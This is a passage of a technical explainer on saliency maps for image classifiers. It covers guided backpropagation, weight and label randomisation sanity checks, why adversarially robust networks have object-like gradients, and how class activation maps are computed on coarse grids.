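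They also altered a photograph of a panda, too slightly to matter to a person, so that the trained VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot. The guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same, as expected of methods that copy the picture, because the picture had barely changed. A user who looked only at the guided backpropagation map would have seen no sign that the network's decision had changed.

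Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, had already found that the choice of output unit matters little. They compared eight versions of the backward pass, combining four rules for rectifiers with two for max pooling. Edges appeared only if the backward pass discarded negative signals. Using the record of which rectifiers were active in the forward pass made the edges much sharper. Using the recorded position of each maximum helped only slightly, and the outline remained recognisable when they sent the pooled signal to the centre of each block instead.

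Both records come from the forward pass, so they depend on the picture and not on the class. To see how much the class adds, Mahendran and Vedaldi held the records fixed and started the backward pass from the most active unit, from a randomly chosen unit, and from a random positive mixture of all units. The maps barely differed, especially when the backward pass started from the deepest layers. They compared the records to the phase of a Fourier transform, which gives the position of each wave's crests. An image rebuilt from the correct phases and random wave heights still shows the edges of the original.

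Mahendran and Vedaldi report the same weak dependence on the chosen class for the plain gradient. This result may be compatible with that of Nie and colleagues, which it seems to contradict, because the two groups compared the maps differently. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the overall look of the maps and found that the gradient highlights whatever foreground object the network has detected, regardless of the chosen class. Nie and colleagues measured differences pixel by pixel. Two speckled patches over the same dog would look alike but could differ at nearly every pixel.

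If the maps highlight foreground objects, they might still be useful for locating them. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on 4,276 ImageNet pictures with object masks. They fed each map to GrabCut, a program that extends a rough marking to a full region by using colours and edges. The figures below are the mean IoU with the masks, in per cent:

| Starting map | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 57.1 | 56.3 |
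| Combined rule, as in guided backpropagation | 55.6 | 56.3 |
| DeconvNet | 48.3 | 48.2 |
| The same central blob for every picture | 46.3 | 46.3 |

The much sharper maps gave no better regions than the fuzzy gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that a map concentrated on the object's boundary leaves holes in the region that GrabCut produces. DeconvNet barely improved on the blob, whose score shows how much of the result comes from GrabCut and from objects being near the centre.

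### Randomising the weights

Nie and colleagues' theory suggests that any saliency method can be tested by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers and checking whether the map changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two experiments that many later papers have repeated.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used a parameter randomisation test, which gives a trained network new random weights and compares its maps with the originals. The cascading version starts with the output layer and works down, so each step destroys more of what the network learned. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The independent version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged. The paper also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on small pictures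 of clothing.

They measured similarity in several ways. Rank correlation measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance, and they computed it with and without the signs of the values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two maps by their averages, their variation, and how much they vary together. Another measure compares the directions of the edges in the maps. As a check, they compared the gradient maps of 50 pictures with random noise, and all these measures were close to zero.

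When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, the plain gradient changed. Guided backpropagation did not, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies it by a Grad-CAM map. One of their networks was trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided backpropagation drew practically the same picture for that network as for one with completely random weights. A radiologist who found the picture convincing would therefore be responding to the X-ray rather than to anything the network had learned.

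Adebayo and colleagues also say that Grad-CAM passes. But on Inception v3, Grad-CAM scored near the top for similarity under SSIM, along with guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so that conclusion depends on the other measures and on how the maps look.

In the maps from integrated gradients and from the product of gradient and input, the bird in a test picture was still visible after several steps of randomisation. The rank correlation of absolute values also stayed high, but the correlation of signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

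Adebayo and colleagues first made their claim in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected that the maps of trained and random networks looked similar because the analysis ignored signs and counted pixels that are zero by construction. If a trained network gives four pixels the values 0, 0, 3, −2 and a random network gives them 0, 0, −3, 2, the maps are opposites, but they become identical when the signs are dropped. With a black baseline, for example, black background pixels get a value of zero whatever the weights are, so the maps agree there. After correcting for both problems, Sundararajan and Taly found no correlation between the maps of the trained and random networks.

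*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* includes the signed comparison and finds the same change in signs. But a map in one colour, without signs, still looks like the bird, so a person cannot tell from it whether the network was trained. Sundararajan and Taly also say more work is needed on how viewers interpret such differences.

### Randomising the labels

In the data randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new pictures, such a network does no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

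The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. Guided backpropagation changed visibly this time, but its maps still covered most of the digit with positive values. Integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, and the digit remained easy to see. A viewer might well take any of these digit-shaped maps for a sensible explanation, even though the network had learned no connection between the shape of a digit and its name.

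This test relates more directly to what led to the decision, because both networks are trained and the only difference is that one has true labels and the other has random ones. But a network has to learn a lot about the pictures to memorise random labels. It may well learn useful edge filters in the process, so some similarity between the maps does not necessarily mean the saliency method is flawed.

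### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in a picture without using a classifier or any training, so its output cannot explain a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues compared edge-detector images with saliency maps of the same photographs and found them strikingly similar. By SSIM, guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to the edge detector, and randomisation also affected these methods least. The detector's lines often fell on parts of the object that seem relevant to its class, such as the outline of a bird. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this invites confirmation bias, since viewers who expect the bird to matter may accept any outline of it as an explanation.

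They also show how edges can appear in a gradient map without training. Their network, like the earlier six-pixel example, applies one filter, then a rectifier, and adds up the results. Even if the filter is random, the pattern of open rectifiers changes at an edge and stays the same across a uniform area, so the edge appears in the map.

This seems to conflict with Nie and colleagues, who found that the plain gradient of a random network is noise. The results differ because of the output weights. Adebayo and colleagues' network adds up the responses, so every output weight is +1 and guided backpropagation has no negative signals to discard. It therefore gives the same map as the plain gradient. When the output weights are random and of both signs, the plain gradient is noise.

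However, a method whose maps look like edge drawings may still depend on the network. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) proposes masks that keep only the pixels sufficient to preserve the network's output, and these often resemble edge drawings too. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the paper compared masks from a trained network with those from a fully randomised copy. Their correlation was 0.28 and their IoU was only 0.04, so the two sets of masks covered almost entirely different places.

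### The choice of task

In a picture of a white digit on black, a trained network's saliency map should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may do the same because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps will then be similar even if the saliency method reflects each network perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this objection to Adebayo and colleagues' choice of data in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They argue that ImageNet may have the same problem because its pictures often show one centred object.

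They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image than a random one. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. Its guided backpropagation map of a whole digit clearly differed from the random network's. In another task, they put a digit and a geometric shape in the same picture, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

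In a version with photographs, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the espresso belonged to the group of classes that determined the label. After fine-tuning on such pairs, a network reached 77% accuracy, and its guided backpropagation map highlighted the espresso. The maps for an untrained network and for one trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures highlighted both halves.

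Yona and Greenfeld judged this from example maps rather than from similarity scores over many pictures, but the examples rule out the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. They also fit the earlier finding that trained convolutional layers filter out part of the picture. A network whose task doesn't depend on the baboon can learn to suppress it, and the baboon then disappears from the map. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks on the same picture. Nie and colleagues computed maps for different classes from the same network, and the maps hardly changed. Guided backpropagation can therefore show which parts of a picture a network's layers let through, but it explains little about why the network chose one class over another.

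### How noise helps a map pass

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report that guided backpropagation, which does badly under randomisation, did better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in a test of faithfulness. Using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks, they replaced the 30 most salient regions of each picture, one after another, with blurred copies. The network's output fell faster when guided backpropagation chose the regions than when those three methods did. It also fell faster with several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Several of the researchers had helped invent LRP.

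Their first explanation concerns SSIM. One factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, the factor is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005, which counts as an almost perfect pass. Two less noisy maps with a covariance of 0.5 get 0.50. A method can therefore improve its result by adding noise, and the plain gradient is noisy to begin with. Binder and colleagues conclude that SSIM after randomisation cannot rank methods, since it mixes the effect of the new weights with the amount of noise in the maps.

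Their other explanation is that randomising from the top preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the intact lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no layer above them can use it, whether trained or random, so a faithful map should leave that pixel dark in both cases. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, the LRP maps kept the outline of a fish and the features of a face, while a lake surface and a lawn stayed dark.

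Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to dominate after the weights of higher layers are randomised. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and every response in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it. Skip connections, used in networks such as ResNet, add to this effect because they carry a layer's input past that layer unchanged. Randomising a single layer of a ResNet-34 left many of its class scores close to their old values, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

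These arguments explain some of the similarity that guided backpropagation shows when only the upper layers are random. They do not explain the X-ray case, where the whole network was random and the map could not reflect anything learned. The blurring test may also favour outlines, because blurring changes edges much more than smooth surfaces. A map that marks the object's edges will therefore tend to pick regions where blurring does damage, whichever class the map is supposed to explain. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their test is imperfect.

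They recommend using randomisation only to establish whether the weights affect a map at all, not to compare methods that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be useless for the task.

### Passing and failing in recent tests

Papers that propose new saliency methods now often report a randomisation test, and some draw broad conclusions from passing it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that the rank correlation between a vision transformer's maps and those from its randomised versions was low, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, since a method that used the weights to generate noise would also pass.

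The same map can also pass or fail depending on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a transformer that produces its own explanation maps. After complete randomisation, the cosine similarity between old and new maps was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the overlap between their most salient 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity can make a smooth map fail because it is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (5, 6, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 5, 6) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 although their brightest cells are in different places. SSIM can produce the opposite error by making a noisy map pass.

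The result also depends on which layers are randomised. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised only the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 and found that the SplitLRP method gave almost identical maps, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Some similarity is expected when all the convolutional layers are intact, but a correlation this high means that the layers that turn features into class scores had practically no influence on the ranking of the pixels, much as Nie and colleagues found for guided backpropagation. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomised from the top down, from the bottom up, and one layer at a time. Its method, which hides random parts of the picture and records the output, produced maps that lost their structure after the first randomised layer in both the top-down and the bottom-up runs. Passing in both directions is more convincing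 than passing from the top down alone, because starting at the bottom removes the strong early responses that Binder and colleagues identified. Some researchers also average the result over several noisy copies of the picture to reduce the influence of noise, a variant that *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists in its review of evaluation methods.

Failing the randomisation test is stronger evidence when all the layers are random, several measures agree, and the picture contains things that the trained network has reason to ignore. Such a failure means that the visible structure of the map does not come from what the network learned. A user can check a single guided backpropagation map by drawing it again for a different class and for a randomised copy of the network. An outline that appears in all three maps is not evidence that the network used it to choose the label.

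## Why do some networks have gradients that look like the object?

Guided backpropagation produces clean lines by discarding part of the derivative, but some networks give recognisable contours with the plain gradient. These networks were trained to keep the right label under small pixel changes chosen to mislead them. This training removes much of the sensitivity that appears as speckle, but a clean gradient does not prove that the network recognises objects by their shape.

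### Training against the worst small change

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to the pixels that makes a classifier give the wrong label. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each picture:

minimise the average of max loss(x + δ), with δ no larger than ε

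An ℓ∞ limit means that no pixel may change by more than ε. An ℓ2 limit restricts the length of the vector δ. In practice, a program finds a damaging δ by taking several gradient steps that raise the loss, then trains the network on the altered picture.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet with broad classes such as "dog" and "bird". The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping the values for display. The researchers called these experiments exploratory. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found a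 similar effect with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging over noisy copies of the picture, so the effect doesn't depend on adversarial training.

Tsipras and colleagues also describe an artificial task that may explain the speckle. One pixel matches the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 pixels each average +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that averages these 10,000 weak pixels is right about 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training favours it. But shifting every weak pixel by 0.06 towards the other class makes it wrong about 99.9% of the time, while a classifier that uses only the single pixel stays at 95%. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weights, so the averaging classifier's map is faint and spread over thousands of pixels, while the single-pixel classifier's map is one bright dot.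 In this task, the second map is cleaner because the classifier uses different pixels, and that change lowers accuracy on unshifted images from about 99.9% to 95%.

### The distance to the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of images at which its label changes. If an image lies far from the boundary, only a large perturbation can change its label. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) relates this distance to how closely the image resembles its gradient.

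Take a linear classifier with two classes and the score f(x) = w · x, whose sign gives the label. A perturbation e reaches the boundary when w · (x + e) = 0, so w · e must equal −w · x. For a fixed length of e, the product w · e is largest in size when e points along w or directly against it, where its size is ‖w‖ × ‖e‖. The shortest sufficient perturbation therefore has the length

|w · x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos θ|

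where θ is the angle between x and w. Since w is also the gradient of f, θ measures how closely the gradient resembles the picture. For the two-pixel picture (3, 4), the weights (1, 0) give a distance of 3. The weights (3, 4), which copy the picture, give 5, the largest distance possible. Etmann and colleagues call the quantity |x · ∇f| / ‖∇f‖ the alignment, so in this case alignment and distance are identical.

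The identity no longer holds when a constant b is added to the score, because the distance becomes |w · x + b| / ‖w‖. With the weights (4, −3) and b = 10, the same picture has an alignment of 0 but a distance of 2. The score of a ReLU network similarly splits into x · ∇f and a term that comes from the network's constants, so the identity can fail there too. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses the distance formula with the constant to show that the distance can exceed the picture's length only by as much as the constant term allows.

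Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet several times, penalizing the size of the loss gradient more or less strongly. Networks with a larger median distance also had a larger median alignment. On handwritten digits, the alignment rose and then levelled off. But within a single ImageNet network, they saw no correlation between distance and alignment across individual pictures. A user therefore can't tell from one clean map that the network's label for that picture is robust.

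Alignment is also a poor measure of how well a gradient matches an object. It compares the gradient with the whole picture, so a gradient that copied the background along with the object would score perfectly. It also ignores the gradient's sign, so a photographic negative of the picture counts as a match. The distance argument gives a reason why gradients might look like the picture, but not why they would single out the object.

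The type of perturbation also affects which weights are best. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can lower a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, whereas an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can lower it by ε times the length of the weight vector. Suppose the picture is (2, 1) and its score must be 2. The weights (0.8, 0.4), proportional to the picture, have the smallest possible length, 0.89, but their absolute sum is 1.2. The weights (1, 0) have the smallest possible absolute sum, 1, but their length is also 1. Resisting ℓ2 perturbations therefore favours weights that copy the picture, while resisting ℓ∞ perturbations favours weights concentrated on a few strong pixels.

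In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026), Lunk, Garreau and colleagues extend this reasoning from linear classifiers to two-layer ReLU networks. They prove that, as the data and the network grow and ε shrinks at suitable rates, a method closely related to ℓ∞ adversarial training selects an optimal classifier that balances low complexity against a small absolute sum of gradients. The proof does not cover deep networks. Sparsity can both help and hurt a map's match with an object's outline, because it darkens the object's interior as well as the background. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks gave sparser maps that sometimes left out structurally relevant regions.

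### Changes that leave the set of natural images

Natural photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids, and researchers often picture them as a thin curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. A small step along the surface leads to another plausible photograph, while a step off it adds something like static. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that robust networks have gradients that make sense to people because these networks are less sensitive to steps off the surface than to steps along it.

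For small noise u, the output changes by about ∇f · u. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, off-surface noise causes the same share of the average squared change as the off-surface part of the gradient contributes to its squared length. Suppose natural images have two pixels that always have the same value. The gradient (3, 1) then splits into (2, 2) along the surface and (1, −1) off it, with squared lengths 8 and 2, so off-surface noise causes 20% of the average squared change. A network that ignores off-surface noise must have a gradient along the surface.

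This equivalence does not explain why robust training has that effect. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a penalty on sensitivity applies in every direction, but the network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart. It can lose sensitivity off the surface without doing worse on the training pictures. They acknowledge that they have not proved this rigorously.

Their experiments fit the suggestion. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods and estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-surface noise than to noise along the surface. Stronger robust training at first reduced sensitivity to off-surface noise and left sensitivity to noise along the surface almost unchanged. Beyond a certain strength, it reduced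 both, and accuracy fell steeply.

Srinivas and colleagues judged the gradients by comparing them with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator, which indicated how to change each picture to make it more probable. The resemblance peaked at intermediate robustness, so a more robust network doesn't always have a more natural-looking gradient. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on this account in choosing adversarially trained networks to guide changes to images.

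Backgrounds also vary from one natural photograph to the next, so a gradient along the surface could still highlight grass or sky. Srinivas and colleagues separate each picture into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which carries none. They prove that an ideal classifier has no gradient on the distractor. They also ran a test on handwritten digits, with an added letter "A" as the distractor. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

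However, the signal can differ from the object. In the earlier example of ducks on water, the water is part of the signal, so even an ideal classifier could have a gradient there.

### BlockMNIST

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) first tested gradients on ordinary image sets. The researchers ranked each picture's pixels by gradient size and made two new data sets, one with only the top-ranked pixels and one with only the bottom-ranked. They trained a new network on each. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom-ranked pixels gave better accuracy whenever the networks saw less than 40% of the pixels, while for adversarially trained ResNets the top-ranked pixels gave better accuracy.

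Such a test measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, not what the original one used. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, where they knew which part of each picture a network could use to predict the label. Each picture stacks two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square with lines through it, which is the same for both labels. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the square changed almost none of their predictions.

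The standard networks' gradients marked both the digit and the square, while the robust networks' marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues propose that the standard gradients show "feature leakage", meaning that they also mark places where informative features appear in other pictures. As this hypothesis predicts, the standard networks' gradients marked only the digit when it was always in the top block.

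Shah and colleagues reproduced the effect with ten-number inputs. In each input, one of the first five numbers is +1 or −1, matching the label, and all the others are 0. A standard network's gradients were equal at all five positions, while the gradients of a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.35 highlighted only the position that held the signal. They also prove that leakage can occur in a very wide network with one hidden layer.

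A simple calculation suggests how robustness can stop the leakage. If the score is the sum of the first five numbers, the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) has a score of 1 and a gradient of 1 at all five positions. Lowering each number by 0.35 changes the score to −0.75 and reverses the label. If the score instead counts only the part of each number beyond +0.5 or −0.5, the same perturbation leaves a score of 0.15, so the label stays the same. The gradient is zero at the four empty positions because their values stay between −0.5 and +0.5.

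The leaked gradient is a correct derivative, because in the first version a small increase at an empty position would raise the score. It misleads viewers only if they take it to show where the evidence is in this picture.

### A shift that softmax ignores

Class scores have a further problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, derive from the softmax function. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of 12 and 10. The amount added can also vary with the picture. For any function g(x),

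f̃ᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) + g(x) for every class i

gives the same probabilities as before, but each score's gradient gains ∇g. If g is 100 times the brightness of the top-left pixel, every map gets a bright dot in that corner and no prediction changes for any picture. A suitable g could draw the outline of a dog just as easily.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a VGG19 network. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the scores highlighted the top-left corner whatever the class, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities stayed the same. Differences between two scores are also unaffected, because g cancels. Etmann and colleagues used such differences in part of their analysis, comparing the predicted class with its closest competitor.

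Switching to probabilities has its own drawback, since their gradients are close to zero when the network is very confident. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also found that gradient methods located the target better when applied to scores. How well a method locates the target therefore doesn't settle whether scores or probabilities better represent the network's decision.

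Adding the same function g of the picture to every class score can change the gradients of the scores, but it leaves the softmax, and therefore the loss, unchanged. This shift can't explain the findings of Tsipras and colleagues, because they used gradients of the loss. Adversarial training does not remove the problem for score gradients, because the shift leaves the loss on perturbed pictures unchanged too. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) describes the gradients of robust classifiers as resistant to arbitrary manipulation, but this cannot be true of score gradients in general.

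Srinivas and Fleuret then ask why score gradients have any visible structure if training constrains them so little. They hypothesise that the scores act as a rough model of what pictures of each class look like. To test this, they generated images that raised a chosen score in an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. A separate classifier recognised the intended class in 59% of the images from the ordinary network. The figure was 73% after training that improved the implicit model of the pictures, 16% after training that worsened it, and 80% after training with a simple penalty on gradient size. The networks that generated better images also had clearer gradient maps.

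They also used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to remove from pictures, then gave the altered pictures to the ordinary network. The two improved networks' gradients identified the ordinary network's least important pixels better than its own gradients did. A map from another network can do well on this test by marking where pictures usually hold useful information, without showing how the ordinary network works.

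### Transformers and large pretrained models

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) found the same contrast in Swin transformers. The loss gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of robust networks resembled the picture, mostly along its edges. They measured gradient size as the sum of absolute values on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The adversarial attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of the full range.

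| Network | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.4% | 0% | 3,013 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 64.0% | 35.0% | 57 |
| Swin-B | Standard | 84.8% | 0% | 3,892 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.9% | 56.2% | 37 |

Saliency maps rescale gradients for display, so a smaller gradient looks cleaner only if its pattern also changes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed that penalizing gradient size is enough to change the pattern. They trained a Swin transformer with this penalty on unaltered pictures only. Its gradients looked much like those of an adversarially trained model, and its accuracy under attack was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% for that model. The penalty failed on a ResNet-50 with ReLU but worked when they replaced ReLU with a smooth function.

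Giving a network gradients that people find meaningful can also make it more robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) showed this in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* by training networks directly to have such gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got a significant gain in robustness on ImageNet just by training a network to concentrate its gradients on edges.

For large pretrained models, the evidence is less direct. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to resist perturbations. The resulting features were better for judging how similar two pictures look, and images reconstructed from them were easier to interpret. These results concern the model's features and don't show whether its gradients follow the outlines of objects.

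### Reliance on shape or less sensitivity elsewhere?

BlockMNIST is the clearest example that a network can have a cleaner gradient without relying on different parts of the image. Both kinds of network depended on the digit and ignored the square, but only the robust ones had gradients confined to the digit. Robust training here had suppressed sensitivity outside the digit.

In other cases, robust training probably also changes the evidence the network uses. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust classifier ignores the weak pixels, and the lower accuracy of the robust networks in the table suggests that they also lost some useful information. We cannot distinguish this change from mere suppression using a gradient map alone.

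It also does not show that the remaining evidence is shape, since fur and feathers contain edges too. Nor do networks that rely more on shape necessarily have gradients that look like the object. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes vision transformers as relying more on global shape than convolutional networks do, yet the standard Swin transformers had gradients that looked like noise. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that claims that robust networks see as people do rest mostly on visualisations and would need experiments with human subjects.

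## How is a class activation map computed, and why can it not follow a contour?

A class activation map divides a class score among the cells of a network's last feature maps, exactly in some networks and approximately in others. A single cell can be wider than a dog's leg, and enlarging the map to the size of the picture blends neighbouring cells. The border of the highlighted region therefore cannot follow a contour closely, even if the classifier has found the whole object.

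### From a class score to a map

The networks that Zhou and colleagues used end in two simple steps. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with the average of its cells. A linear layer then multiplies each average by a weight for the class and adds up the products. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of feature map k in row i and column j, Z the number of cells in a map, and wₖ the weight of map k for the chosen class. The class score is

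S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

where Σₖ adds over the feature maps and Σᵢⱼ over the cells. The order of the additions makes no difference to the result, so the same score is also

S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

M is the class activation map. Its average equals the class score, so each cell's value shows how much that cell adds to or subtracts from the score. Many classifiers also add a constant for each class that doesn't come from any cell. Zhou and colleagues set this constant to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy.

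Here is an example with two feature maps of four cells each:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| CAM for a class with weights 3 and −1 | 12 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| CAM for a class with weights 0 and 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Both classes have a score of 2, but their maps mark different cells because each class applies its own weights to the same feature maps.

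Grad-CAM replaces the weight wₖ with the average gradient of the score over feature map k:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

In a network with global average pooling, raising one cell of feature map k by 1 raises the map's average by 1/Z and the score by wₖ/Z. The gradient is therefore wₖ/Z at every cell, and so is its average. Grad-CAM then equals ReLU(M/Z). For the class with weights 3 and −1, the values before the ReLU are 3, −0.5, −0.5 and 0, a quarter of those in the table. The ReLU changes the two negative values to 0. Rescaling the map for display removes the constant factor 1/Z, so the two methods differ only by the ReLU in such a network.

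Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because cells with negative values probably belong to other classes. Removing it raised the localization error on ImageNet from 59.7% to 75.0%, where a picture counts as an error if either the label or the box is wrong.

### A grid of 49 cells

In a typical convolutional network, a picture of 224 × 224 pixels ends up as a grid of 7 × 7 cells, so its class activation map has 49 numbers for 50,176 pixels. Neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart in the picture, a distance called the total stride. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) lists twelve networks, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets and Inceptions, and all twelve have a total stride of 32.

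Suppose that a classifier is perfect and that the object is a square 96 pixels wide, which starts 16 pixels into a cell both horizontally and vertically. In each direction it covers half a cell, two full cells and another half. A map made of whole cells has to include or exclude each partly covered cell:

| Cells marked | Area marked (pixels) | IoU with the object |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 cells that the object touches | 16,384 | 0.56 |
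| The 4 cells wholly inside the object | 4,096 | 0.44 |
| The 12 cells that the object at least half fills | 12,288 | 0.62 |

No other choice of whole cells gives an IoU above 0.62. If the same object started exactly on a cell boundary, nine cells would match it, giving an IoU of 1. A map's score therefore depends partly on where the object lies relative to the grid.

A finer grid reduces the loss. With cells of 16 pixels and the object starting 8 pixels into a cell, the covering block has an IoU of 0.73 and the block of interior cells 0.69. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of several networks to get finer grids. With five guesses per picture, GoogLeNet's localisation error fell from 49.3% on a 7 × 7 grid to 43.0% on a 14 × 14 grid, although its classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. They attributed the improvement to the grid, but they had also added a convolutional layer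 and trained the network further, so the comparison does not isolate the grid's effect.

Class activation maps follow the thin parts of an object least well. Suppose the 96-pixel square has a leg 10 pixels wide and 80 pixels long, running straight down within one column of 32-pixel cells. The top 16 pixels of the leg lie within the block of 16 cells, and the rest passes through two more cells, filling 31% of each. Marking those two cells adds 640 pixels of leg and 1,408 pixels of background. The IoU is 0.54 with the two cells and 0.55 without them, so a region that omits most of the leg scores slightly higher than one that includes it all. A rule that accepts only cells wholly inside the object cannot include the leg, because the leg is narrower than a cell.

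### What interpolation adds

Viewers rarely see the individual cells because software enlarges the map before displaying it, usually by bilinear interpolation. This method places each cell's value at the centre of its square and gives every pixel a weighted average of the values at the four nearest centres. Halfway between the centres of neighbouring cells with values of 1 and 0, the enlarged map has a value of 0.5. The enlarged map looks smooth, but all 50,176 of its values are calculated from the original 49.

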